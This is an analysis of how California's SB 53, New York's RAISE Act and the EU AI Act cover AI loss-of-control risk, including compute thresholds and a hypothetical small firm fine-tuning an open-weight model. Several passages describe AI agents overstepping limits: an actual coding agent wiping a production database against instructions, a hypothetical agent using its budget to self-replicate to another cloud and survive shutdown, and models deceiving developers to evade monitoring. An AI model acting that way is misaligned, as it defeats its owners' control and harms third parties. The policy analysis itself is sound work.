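# Loss-of-control risks that frontier AI regulation does not cover

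## What frontier rules cover and what loss of control means

Frontier AI regulation is law that applies to developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write text, produce software and carry out tasks on a computer. These laws typically require developers to test their models for dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. Many developers also publish a frontier safety framework, a policy that sets out which dangerous capabilities they test for and how they respond to any they find. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that governments initiated at the 2023 AI Safety Summit.

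Lawmakers wrote frontier AI rules with a handful of very large companies in mind. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, describes the aim as keeping regulatory burdens on the big companies best able to bear them, and off users. The rules address loss of control along with other dangers such as weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and mass persuasion. But people can lose control of an AI system they did not develop. Anyone, including a sole trader or a five-person firm, can download a capable model, change it and put it to work. It is unclear whether frontier rules apply to them and, if not, whether anyone else's duties cover the risk.

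### Loss of control

Loss of control here means that an AI system acts outside anyone's effective direction and people cannot readily stop or correct it. Published definitions differ in how severe the loss must be. The *International AI Safety Report* uses the term only when regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) can sign to show how they comply with EU law, defines it more broadly as the risk of humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".

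Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the research organisation Apollo Research, point to a coding agent that wiped a company's production database after being explicitly told to change nothing. The case arguably fits the EU wording, because nobody was reliably directing the agent, but it falls well short of the stricter definition, because people easily regained control.

Stix and colleagues propose three degrees of loss of control instead of a single threshold. A "deviation" causes some harm and is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is hard, though possible, to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and maximally severe, as in human extinction. To place scenarios on this scale, they searched 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, but could estimate the economic damage for only 12. They set the threshold between deviation and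 bounded loss at about $1.4 billion of economic damage, a figure adapted from a US government risk assessment. Twelve scenarios are too few to estimate likelihood, but the scale is useful for distinguishing a deleted database from human extinction. For small operators, difficulty of containment is a more helpful test than the dollar threshold. An agent that keeps copying itself to new servers for a week while its owner tries to stop it has escaped control, even if it costs only a few thousand dollars.

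Misuse differs from loss of control in that a person sets out to do harm and the AI system does what the person wants. The EU code lists loss of control separately from cyberattacks and from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. But misuse can lead to loss of control. A fraudster might tell an agent to keep running no matter what, then be unable to switch it off. Someone might also deliberately build or instruct a system to undermine human control, out of malice or a belief that AI systems should have fewer restrictions. The *International AI Safety Report* treats how common these motives are as highly uncertain. Loss of control can also lead to a cyberattack. An agent with an innocent task might break into a stranger's server because the server holds something it needs. No human would have ordered that attack, so rules that depend on identifying a bad actor would not cover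 it.

The *International AI Safety Report* argues that loss of control requires three conditions together. The system needs sufficient capabilities, such as evading oversight and carrying out long plans. It also needs a propensity to use them against people's wishes, which may come from misalignment, meaning goals that conflict with what its developers or users intend. Finally, it needs a deployment environment that gives it the opportunity, which depends on how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI system can reach, and what its owner permits it to do, such as running code, making payments or opening accounts. For example, an agent with access to cloud computing has opportunities to copy itself that a customer-service chatbot lacks.

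Developers shape a system's capabilities and propensities, mostly in training, while the deployer decides most of its environment. Stix and colleagues focus their practical advice on the environment, partly because researchers understand capabilities and propensities so poorly, and recommend giving a system only the permissions its task requires. A deployer can apply that advice immediately, but a developer whose model runs on someone else's machine can only include it in the documentation.

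### Open weights, derivatives and agents

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it turns an input into an output. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers, and users send requests to them. This lets the developer watch for problems, install a fix for everyone at once and cut off a customer. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, run them on their own or rented hardware and change them.

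Open release has large benefits. Researchers can study the model, a hospital can keep patient data on its own machines, and people without hundreds of millions of dollars can adapt a strong model to a neglected language. Open release is also irreversible. A repository can take the model down, but people keep the copies they already have, and the developer cannot make them install an update. Users can also remove an open model's safeguards more easily than those of a closed model. The *International AI Safety Report* put the best open models less than a year behind the best closed ones at the end of 2025.

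A derivative is a model made by changing another model. The most common method is fine-tuning, or further training on a comparatively small set of examples, such as legal documents or medical notes. Other methods merge the weights of several models or compress one model so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Someone who makes a derivative of another developer's model is a downstream modifier.

An agent scaffold can change what a model can do without changing its weights. It is software that gives the model tools and a memory and runs it in a loop. The model generates an action, the scaffold carries it out and returns the result, and this repeats, perhaps hundreds of times, until the task is done. Caputo notes that the EU's AI Act is written in terms of general-purpose "models", which looked reasonable when it was drafted but fits less well as "systems" and "agents" become significant sources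 of risk. The deployer is the person or company that puts such a system to use.

### Training compute and the case for regulating by it

Most frontier rules pick out models or developers by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, offers a helpful comparison: a chip's performance is like a car's speed, while compute is like the distance travelled. A common rule of thumb for estimating the distance is

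C = 6ND

where C is training compute, N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Parameters are, for practical purposes, the weights. Tokens are the words and fragments of words in the training text. "Active" matters because some models use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token. The 6 comes from roughly two operations per parameter to process a token (a multiplication and an addition) and roughly four more to work out how each parameter should change. A model with 100 billion active parameters and 50 trillion training tokens comes to 6 × 10^11 × 5×10^13, or 3×10^25 operations.

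A compute threshold is a set number of operations used to train a model. The EU's threshold is 10^25 operations, while California and New York combine a compute threshold with a revenue test.

The case for compute thresholds dates from a time when governments had little else to go on. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) sets it out carefully. Compute correlates with capability. Researchers had found "scaling laws", by which a model's prediction errors fall regularly as training compute rises, and models with fewer errors tend to have more abilities. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, from the model's design and the amount of data, and knows the figure before release. Cloud companies can check it without seeing trade secrets. Compute is also hard to game, because a developer who uses less of it with the same methods generally gets a weaker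 model. And because compute costs money, a high threshold spares startups and academics. On Heim and Koessler's figures, 10^26 operations cost about $70 million in computing alone.

They called compute a "very crude proxy" for risk because compute predicts errors, errors predict capabilities, and capabilities predict risk, each imperfectly. They wanted to use it as an initial filter, followed by closer tests of the models it flags.

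Heim and Koessler recommended counting only the compute used in pre-training, the long first stage of training. Fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute, and measuring every fine-tuned derivative again would be "extremely burdensome" and would bring in many more regulated parties. The omission of small modifiers was therefore deliberate, and the reasons for it still matter. Heim and Koessler also acknowledged that fine-tuning and similar techniques could improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. They proposed that developers fine-tune their models during safety tests to bring out abilities that later users might unlock.

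### The early objection: models that slip past the line

In *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, a thesis written in July 2024 and posted that December, Kembery (2024) took the same 5- to 20-fold figure as a reason for alarm. Kembery argues that compute-based governance relies on a "Big Compute" picture of AI, in which powerful models are few, expensive and easy to find, and that five developments undermine this picture: small, hidden, augmented, decentralised and open-weight (SHADOW) models.

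Small models are a problem because the compute needed for a given level of ability keeps falling. Kembery cites an estimate that the efficiency of language models doubles every 8.4 months, with a plausible range of 5.3 to 13 months. At the central rate, matching a model trained with 3×10^25 operations would take about 4×10^24 operations two years later. That is below the EU threshold, and the figure would still be below it at the slow end of the range.

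Hidden models escape notice because they fall below a threshold, their developers fail to report them, or they come from another jurisdiction. Augmented models gain abilities after training through better prompting, scaffolds or fine-tuning, so an old model can become dangerous long after its release. Kembery suggests thinking of a high-water mark instead of a frontier, with every model below the mark still a possible source of risk. Open weights make it easier to hide and augment models, since nobody has to pay for the original training again.

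Decentralised training, in which many scattered machines share the work, was the weakest of the five on the evidence available at the time. Kembery reports that the Akash network offered 85 high-end chips, while a mid-sized AI company might own 5,400. He concedes that the approach did not yet play a significant role.

The thesis mainly addresses misuse, in which malicious people get hold of dangerous capabilities. Its argument applies only partly to loss of control. A threshold that misses a model also misses any misalignment the model has, but accidents can happen without malicious intent, and the thesis covers careful owners whose agents go wrong in less depth. Heim and Koessler held that most AI requirements should not depend on compute, and that rules for particular uses, together with ordinary liability and criminal law, should deal with much of what compute thresholds miss. The disagreement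 is over whether those other rules do cover these cases.

### A five-person firm

A hypothetical firm of five people downloads the open-weight model from the calculation above, which has 100 billion active parameters and took 3×10^25 operations to train on 50 trillion tokens. The original model is above the EU's threshold but below 10^26, the threshold in a 2023 US executive order that President Trump later revoked. The firm fine-tunes the model on 100 million tokens from its own business. By the same rule of thumb, this takes 6 × 10^11 × 10^8, or 6×10^19 operations, one five-hundred-thousandth of the original training. At Heim and Koessler's prices, the computing would cost about $21 million for the original run and about $42 for the fine-tuning. Even if the fine-tuning actually cost fifty times more, a small firm could easily afford it.

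The firm then runs its derivative on rented chips, inside a scaffold that can execute commands and spend money. Nobody at the firm intends any harm. The firm is both a downstream modifier and a deployer. The developer is another company, possibly on another continent, that has never heard of the firm. Two other businesses are also involved, the repository that supplied the download and the company that rents out the chips.

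Suppose the agent, while working on an ordinary task, uses its budget to open an account with a second cloud company and starts a copy of itself there. When the firm shuts down the first machine, the copy keeps running. The agent already had its full weights on the machine where it ran, whereas an agent built on a closed model would have to steal its weights first or keep sending requests to a developer who can refuse them.

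Whether a rule addresses this depends on who bears the duty, what triggers it, and whether the party responsible can still act once control is slipping. The duty could fall on the developer, the firm, or one of the businesses in between. If the trigger is the compute used to train the original model, the firm's $42 of fine-tuning is unlikely to trigger the duty, and adding a payment card to the scaffold uses no training compute.

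People drafting a rule around testing before release most easily forget that last question. The original developer may have tested thoroughly and can publish a corrected model, but it cannot shut down the firm's copy. The repository can delete its download page, but that does not affect a model already running elsewhere. The chip company can shut off its own machine if somebody tells it which one. The firm can revoke the payment card and the passwords, which may be enough in the first hour if one of the five is watching.

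## California and New York: a compute line and a revenue test

California was the first US state to enact a law specifically on frontier AI safety, according to *California's SB 53*, from the Future of Privacy Forum. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law on September 29, 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. New York has passed a close copy that takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois also has a frontier AI law. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the think tank AEI, compares all three.

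### Who SB 53 covers

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model (roughly, a general-purpose model) that took more than 10^26 operations to train. A "frontier developer" is, broadly, a person or company that has trained or started to train such a model. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

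The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification. Heim and Koessler had recommended counting only pre-training, which would exclude some models that the law covers. For example, a model trained with 8×10^25 operations of pre-training and 3×10^25 of reinforcement learning is a frontier model under SB 53, because the total is 1.1×10^26, but it would not be one if only pre-training counted.

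Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. A developer below the revenue threshold need only give a website, a way to get in touch, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any restrictions. Its report need not contain any safety results. Large frontier developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators were involved.

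Large frontier developers must publish a frontier safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company decides which capabilities are dangerous, what it does about them, how it protects unreleased weights and how it handles risks from using its models internally. The company must review the framework every year and justify any material change within 30 days. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of the risks from internal use, every three months unless it sets another reasonable schedule.

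SB 53 mostly requires large developers to state their own policies and follow them, and it doesn't set a level of safety that a model has to meet. The state attorney general can seek fines from large frontier developers of up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of such a developer's annual revenue. Smaller frontier developers also have publishing and reporting duties, but the act sets no fine for breaking them. Employees can sue either kind of developer under the act's whistleblower rules.

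### What counts as losing control

In SB 53's opening findings, the legislature names loss of control as one of the catastrophic risks that advanced AI could pose. The act's operative definition of "catastrophic risk" includes a frontier model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". The act also defines "deploy" to include making a model available for others to modify or copy, which describes an open-weight release. A large developer that releases an open-weight model therefore has to consider whether it might escape the control of a user who downloads it.

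However, a risk is catastrophic under the act only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. That is slightly below the $1.4 billion at which Stix and colleagues say "bounded" loss of control begins, so most of what they call deviations fall outside the definition. The act also excludes harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model itself did not materially contribute, such as when a faulty agent scaffold deletes files on its own.

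Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. SB 53 lists four kinds:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or takes them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and does harm;
- loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury;
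- a frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

The act does not define "loss of control" in the third item, but the injury requirement is enough to decide most cases. An agent that escapes its owner's control and runs up bills on other people's servers has not caused a reportable loss of control if nobody is injured, however long it runs. Deception is reportable even without injury, but only if the model deceives its frontier developer, so a model that hides its activity from a deployer doesn't meet the definition.

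An autonomous cyberattack that injures nobody and costs less than $1 billion is therefore reportable only if it involves this kind of deception. In 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. Newton (2026) points out in *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* that OpenAI published more detail about the attack than it was required to. The public would have learned little even from a report filed under SB 53, because the act exempts incident reports from California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services will instead publish anonymised, aggregated information each year, starting in 2027.

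### New York's amended law

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on December 19, 2025, after negotiating changes that lawmakers had yet to pass. She signed the amendment containing those changes on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals the earlier version and copies California's definitions almost word for word. The two states' laws now differ mainly in reporting and enforcement.

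| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, as amended) |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Frontier model | More than 10^26 operations | Same |
| Large frontier developer | More than $500 million in annual revenue | Same |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determining, or having good reason to believe, that one occurred |
| Largest fine (large developers only) | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
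| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Distilled models | No special rule | No special rule |

New York also requires large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement, renew it every two years and help pay for the office. The penalty for failing to file very probably doesn't apply to companies that only run somebody else's model. Its wording, read alone, could include even small ones, because it refers to "any person" who develops, deploys or operates a "large frontier model", a term the act never defines. But the penalty is only for failing to file a statement that the section requires, and the section requires one only from large frontier developers.

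The last row of the table would have been different under an earlier version of the New York State Senate's bill. Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. It can pass on much of the teacher's ability at a fraction of the cost, and neither current law counts the teacher's compute towards the student's total. The earlier version of the bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million, as well as any model distilled from one of them. By the time the governor first signed the act, the distillation clause applied only to distilled models that cost more than $5 million in compute, according to the law firm A&O Shearman in *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*.

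At Heim and Koessler's prices, $5 million buys about 7×10^24 operations. The first signed version could therefore have covered a student model trained with less than a tenth of the compute that the law now requires. It would have exempted hobbyists and most small businesses while covering a well-funded company that copied a frontier model cheaply. The amendment dropped this coverage to match California's law.

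### Fine-tuning a model already above the threshold

Suppose a company releases the weights of a model trained with 2×10^26 operations, and a small firm fine-tunes it with another 6×10^19. The fine-tuned model is probably a frontier model, since the count includes both the original run and later fine-tuning. The firm is less clearly a frontier developer. Under SB 53, someone who trains a frontier model is a frontier developer only if "the person has used, or intends to use" enough computing power on it to pass the threshold. New York's definition is the same.

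The more natural reading is that the firm would need to have used 10^26 operations itself. If someone else's compute counted, the clause would be redundant, because anybody who trained a frontier model would qualify without it. The legislature also stated that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. Someone could argue instead that the firm has "trained" a model whose total includes the original run, and that courts must construe the act liberally to achieve its purposes. That argument seems weaker, but the text doesn't rule it out.

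The case is harder when two companies each do a substantial part of the training. Suppose one trains an open-weight model with 9×10^25 operations and another adds 2×10^25 operations of reinforcement learning. The total is 1.1×10^26, but neither company used that much itself. The act counts modifications that "the developer" applies to "a preceding foundation model", but it doesn't define "developer" on its own or say whether the developer must have made the preceding model. If that is required, the combined model isn't a frontier model; otherwise it is one, but at least on the natural reading it has no frontier developer. Either way, neither company has to publish a transparency report.

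The original developer's responsibility for derivatives is also unclear. The developer must report critical safety incidents "pertaining to one or more of its frontier models", but the act doesn't specify whether a copy fine-tuned by someone else still counts as one of its models. If the weights are open, the developer may never hear about the incident. Members of the public can send reports to the Office of Emergency Services, but the office only has to review reports from frontier developers. Under New York's law, a large developer may also argue that another person is responsible for a harm, and it would presumably do so if a downstream modifier had removed its safeguards.

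### Frontier capability below 10^26 operations

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year had used less than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, also wrote that public estimates of Claude's training compute had typically been too high, and that better algorithms had contributed the most to recent growth in capability. The forum user backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, reports that Anthropic's Sam McCandlish clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after pre-training. The figure therefore appears to count roughly the same operations as SB 53 does.

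Anthropic may still be covered by the law despite its disclosure. The word "most" in the disclosure allows for some models above the threshold, and Vladimir Nesov, replying to fellow forum user backslashN, guesses that the company's most powerful families, Mythos and Fable, are among them. One such model is enough, because the definition applies to anyone who "has trained" a frontier model. A developer therefore stays covered even if all its later models are smaller.

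Neither state's law covers a company with no model above the compute threshold, even if its product is as capable as a covered rival's. For example, suppose two companies each have $2 billion in revenue, four times the revenue threshold. Company A trained one model with 3×10^26 operations and later a better one with 8×10^25. Company B trained only a model as good as A's second, also with 8×10^25. Only Company A is a large frontier developer, which must publish a framework and can be fined.

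Even for Company A, SB 53's transparency reports, incident reports and compulsory framework cover only frontier models, and A's better model isn't one. The act encourages reports of incidents involving other foundation models but doesn't require them. A could therefore release its most capable model without any of the paperwork that its older one needed. The act penalises large developers for breaching their own frameworks, so if A chose to include smaller models in its framework, the state could arguably fine it for not complying. The whistleblower rules are broader than the rest of the act and protect A's safety staff when they report a catastrophic danger from any foundation model, however much compute it took. B's staff have to rely on general employment law.

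Efficiency gains will make cases like B's more common if they continue. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put them at about sixfold a year, meaning that a given level of performance needs about a sixth as much training compute one year later. If a capability takes 10^26 operations today, the compute it takes after *t* years is

C(t) = 10^26 / 6^t

After one year, that comes to 1.7×10^25 operations. It falls below the EU's threshold of 10^25 after about 15 months, when 6^t exceeds 10. Kembery used a slower estimate, in which efficiency doubles every 8.4 months. That is about 2.7-fold a year and would take 28 months to reach the same point. The table applies both rates, with costs based on Heim and Koessler's figure of $70 million for 10^26 operations and no change in the price of computing.

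| Years from now | Compute needed at sixfold a year | Cost | Compute needed at 2.7-fold a year | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | $70 million | 10^26 | $70 million |
| 1 | 1.7×10^25 | $12 million | 3.7×10^25 | $26 million |
| 2 | 2.8×10^24 | $1.9 million | 1.4×10^25 | $10 million |
| 3 | 4.6×10^23 | $320,000 | 5.1×10^24 | $3.6 million |

These are extrapolations, and the later rows are less reliable. They also assume that everyone has access to the improved methods. Leading companies keep many of theirs secret, so a newcomer may need far more compute than Anthropic to get the same result. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. For the next year or so, the companies most likely to match frontier models below the threshold are other well-funded laboratories, which is still a problem because the law is supposed to cover them.

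The disclosure also weakens Heim and Koessler's argument that compute is hard to game, because that argument assumed that methods stay the same. Methods are changing quickly, so a company that wanted to avoid SB 53 could now stay at 9×10^25 operations and give up much less capability than it would have two years earlier.

### Thresholds as a first filter

California had expert advice on this problem before it passed SB 53. In 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter bill, and convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53*, 2025). The group's *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) compared thresholds based on the developer (such as its number of employees), cost (such as training compute), the model's measured capabilities and risks, and the model's effects in the world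 (such as its number of users).

The group considered general measures of company size mostly unsuitable, because a small company can build a dangerous model and a huge retailer may use AI only in harmless ways. It found training compute the most attractive of the cost measures, because developers know it early and can calculate it fairly easily, but advised combining it with other measures for most purposes. Risk evaluations and evidence of real-world impact are closer to what regulators care about, but they are harder to standardise, and some of the evidence arrives only after release. The group urged lawmakers to include ways to change both the numbers and the measures.

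SB 53 applies its heavier duties only to companies that exceed both 10^26 operations of compute and $500 million in revenue. The revenue condition exempts more companies and cannot bring in a dangerous model that the compute threshold has missed. A rule that covered models above either a compute threshold or a tested level of capability would include such a model, but it would require testing many more models.

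Compute thresholds can fairly be defended as a first filter, which is all Heim and Koessler meant them to be. A crude filter works well enough if its mistakes are mostly false alarms, because closer tests can then clear the harmless models. Under SB 53, however, no later step examines models below the 10^26 threshold. As those come to include some of the best models in the world, the threshold becomes harder to defend as a first filter.

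The other reply is that the state can change the number. By January 1, 2027, and every year after, the California Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. Its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page includes a form for outside input. There is also political interest in changes. In August 2026 OpenAI itself said that SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards", as Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. In November the Governor of California announced next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight (*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

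But the department can only recommend changes, and the legislature has to pass them. SB 53 was proposed on January 7, 2025, and the governor signed it almost nine months later, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws. If the legislature acted on a recommendation in January 2027 at the same pace, the new threshold would probably apply from January 2028. If the compute needed for a given capability kept falling sixfold a year, it would by then be a sixth of what it was in January 2027.

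The instructions for the review also direct it away from small operators. The department must keep "frontier model" aimed at models at the frontier and "large frontier developer" aimed at well-resourced companies. It must also favour simple definitions that developers can apply before training and outsiders can verify, and compute meets these criteria better than capability tests do. However, the legislature found that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that further legislation may then be needed.

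A lower threshold also has opponents. On November 30, 2026, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objected to a proposed federal threshold of 10^25 operations. He argued that it could impose costs on smaller developers and so help better-funded laboratories, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Sacks put the threshold about 100 times below the roughly 10^27 operations of leading models. Kaplan's disclosure four days later suggests a smaller gap, since a model just under 10^26 is less than ten times above the proposed threshold. The concern about costs is still reasonable, because a 10^25 run costs about $7 million at Heim and Koessler's prices, which a well-funded startup can afford. As efficiency improved, a fixed threshold would also cover more capable models from ever smaller companies.

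### The five-person firm under the state laws

The model that the five-person firm fine-tuned took 3×10^25 operations to train, less than a third of the California and New York threshold. Fine-tuning brings the total to 3.000006×10^25, so the derivative is not a frontier model and the firm is not a frontier developer. The company that trained the original model owes no transparency report for it under either law, even if that company is a large frontier developer because of a different, larger model.

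Lowering the threshold to 10^25 operations would cover the original model and perhaps its developer. On the natural reading of "the person has used", it would still not cover the firm, which itself used only 6×10^19 operations, about 1/170,000 of that threshold. To cover the firm by compute alone, lawmakers would need either a threshold so low that it covered almost every AI project in the state or a rule that counted the original developer's compute toward the total of everyone who modified the model.

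If a court counted the original model's compute toward the derivative, and that compute was above 10^26 operations, the firm would be a frontier developer, though not a large one. Because it uses the derivative only internally, it wouldn't have "deployed" the model in the act's sense and would need no transparency report. It would still have to avoid materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, follow the whistleblower rules and report critical safety incidents.

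The agent's escape to a second cloud company would probably not be one of those incidents, because nobody has died or been injured and the damage is far below $1 billion. If the agent had hidden the copy from the firm, the deception clause might apply, but only if the episode also showed materially increased catastrophic risk. If the firm failed to report the escape, neither state's law would let the attorney general fine it, because its revenue is too low.

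SB 53 expressly preserves duties under other laws, so if the copy broke into somebody's server, the victim could sue the firm. But SB 53 doesn't require anyone to find the copy or shut it down. The firm could send a voluntary report to the Office of Emergency Services, which may or may not review it.

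## The European Union: when a modified model counts as a new one

The five-person firm's open-weight model, at 3×10^25 operations, is below the state thresholds but at three times the threshold in the EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. The Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, to anyone who places such a model on the EU market, wherever they are based and whatever their revenue. The model's developer therefore has safety duties in Europe that it doesn't have under either state's law.

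The Act defines a model's provider as whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under their own name. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, says in its FAQ that the rules for general-purpose models apply only to providers. The rules therefore apply to the firm only if its fine-tuning makes it the provider of a new model.

The Act doesn't specify when a modified model counts as a new one, so companies rely on the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

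### Two tiers of general-purpose models

Under the guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate language or turn text into images or video. A model that can only transcribe speech doesn't count, however much compute it took. Providers must document the model for regulators and for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. None of these duties requires them to assess loss of control.

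The upper tier covers models with "systemic risk", meaning models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations belongs in this tier. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure or learning that it will. The provider can try to show that the model is less capable than expected for its training compute, but it can't avoid the classification by pointing to its safeguards. Providers in this tier must test their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

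The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 operations if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. A model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from 60 independent experts, whose role its *AI Scientific Panel* page describes. This power, which California and New York lack, lets the EU cover a frontier model trained with less compute. But the Commission has to find the model first, and until it designates a model below the threshold, it doesn't expect the provider to notify it or follow the safety rules.

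The Commission can change the 10^25 threshold through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation, whereas California's legislature would have to pass a new law. Reviewing the threshold was one of the Commission's priorities for 2026, according to an internal note cited in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

There is also some disagreement about what "most advanced" means. The Commission expects the required level of capability to change over time. In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg argue for a fairly fixed level, because otherwise a model could leave the upper tier when newer ones overtook it, without becoming any safer. This matters particularly for open-weight models, since people can keep running old copies for years.

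Providers of open-source models in the lower tier don't have to produce the two sets of documentation or, if they are outside the EU, appoint a representative there. They still need a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. To qualify, they must publish the weights and let anyone use, modify and redistribute the model without paying. A licence doesn't qualify if it allows only research or requires a separate agreement above a certain number of users, but it can include proportionate safety restrictions.

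This exemption does not cover systemic-risk models, so the company that released the firm's 3×10^25 model has to meet every duty in both tiers, even though it gave the model away.

### Loss of control in the Code of Practice

The European Commission includes loss of control over a model among the systemic risks that upper-tier providers must assess and reduce. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral have committed to showing that they comply through the voluntary Code of Practice, as Endal, Vcric and colleagues (2025) note in *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*. A provider that doesn't sign the code must show compliance by other adequate means.

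Loss of control is one of four risks that signatories must assess for every systemic-risk model. They have to evaluate the model, decide whether the risks are acceptable and report their reasoning to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

The Code asks signatories to test a model with scaffolding and tools like those they expect people to use with it. A developer that expects people to build coding agents should therefore test the model in a loop that can execute commands. But the developer cannot test the scaffold that the five-person firm will write a year later, with its own payment card and passwords.

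The Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission says that an agent typically contains a general-purpose model and is itself an AI system, so the rules for both can apply. It calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary at this stage" and has invited bids for technical help with evaluating their safety.

The guidelines treat everything a provider does to its own model after the main pre-training run starts as part of the same model's lifecycle, and the provider must keep assessing the model's risks throughout. When someone else modifies the model, the original provider's responsibility for the result is less clear.

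The duty to report serious incidents belongs to the model's provider. The AI Office considers that these incidents include cyberattacks and cases in which a model copies its own weights out of the place where they were stored. This is much broader than California's reporting rule for loss of control because nobody has to be injured. If the firm's agent copied itself to a second cloud company, the event might qualify, although a lawyer could argue that weights anyone can download can't be stolen. Even if it did qualify, the original developer probably wouldn't know about the escape, and the firm would have no duty to report it under these rules unless it had become a provider itself.

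### The one-third rule

The guidelines start from the principle that most modifications shouldn't create a new provider. A downstream modifier becomes one only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Because that is difficult for a company to judge, the Commission adds an indicative test based on compute:

C_mod > C_orig / 3

Here C_mod is the compute used for the modification and C_orig is the compute used to train the original model. The threshold is relative because the same fine-tuning data takes more compute to process on a larger model. Under the rule of thumb C = 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of training data, N cancels out. For ordinary fine-tuning, the test is therefore roughly whether the modifier used more than a third as much data as the original developer.

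Modifiers don't always know how much compute the original model took. If they can't reasonably find out or make an estimate, the guidelines substitute a third of the relevant tier's threshold:

- about 3.3×10^24 operations if the original is a systemic-risk model;
- about 3.3×10^22 operations if it is any other general-purpose model.

A modifier who exceeds the threshold takes on duties that depend on the tier. In the lower tier, the duties cover only the modification, so the modifier documents what it changed and applies the copyright policy and data summary to the data it added. If the original is a systemic-risk model, the Commission presumes that the modified one is too, and the modifier takes on the full set of safety duties, including notification and risk assessment. The Commission argues that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change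 the systemic risk.

This reasoning seems to leave the original provider responsible for smaller modifications, on the assumption that it can foresee them. That is reasonable when, for example, a developer knows people will fine-tune its model on legal documents, but weaker if a small amount of training can change a model's behaviour in unexpected ways.

The table applies the test to four modifications by companies that didn't develop the original model.

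| Original model | Modification | Share of original compute | Is the modifier a provider under the compute test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3×10^25 | 6×10^19 (the five-person firm) | 0.0002% | No |
| 3×10^25 | 1.2×10^25 | 40% | Yes, with full systemic-risk duties |
| 9×10^24 | 2×10^24 | 22% | No, although the total is 1.1×10^25 |
| 9×10^24 | 3.5×10^24 | 39% | Yes, probably with full systemic-risk duties |

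In the last case, the original model isn't presumed to have systemic risk, but the guidelines count the compute used to produce any existing weights toward the cumulative total. That brings the modified model to 1.25×10^25 operations, which is above the threshold.
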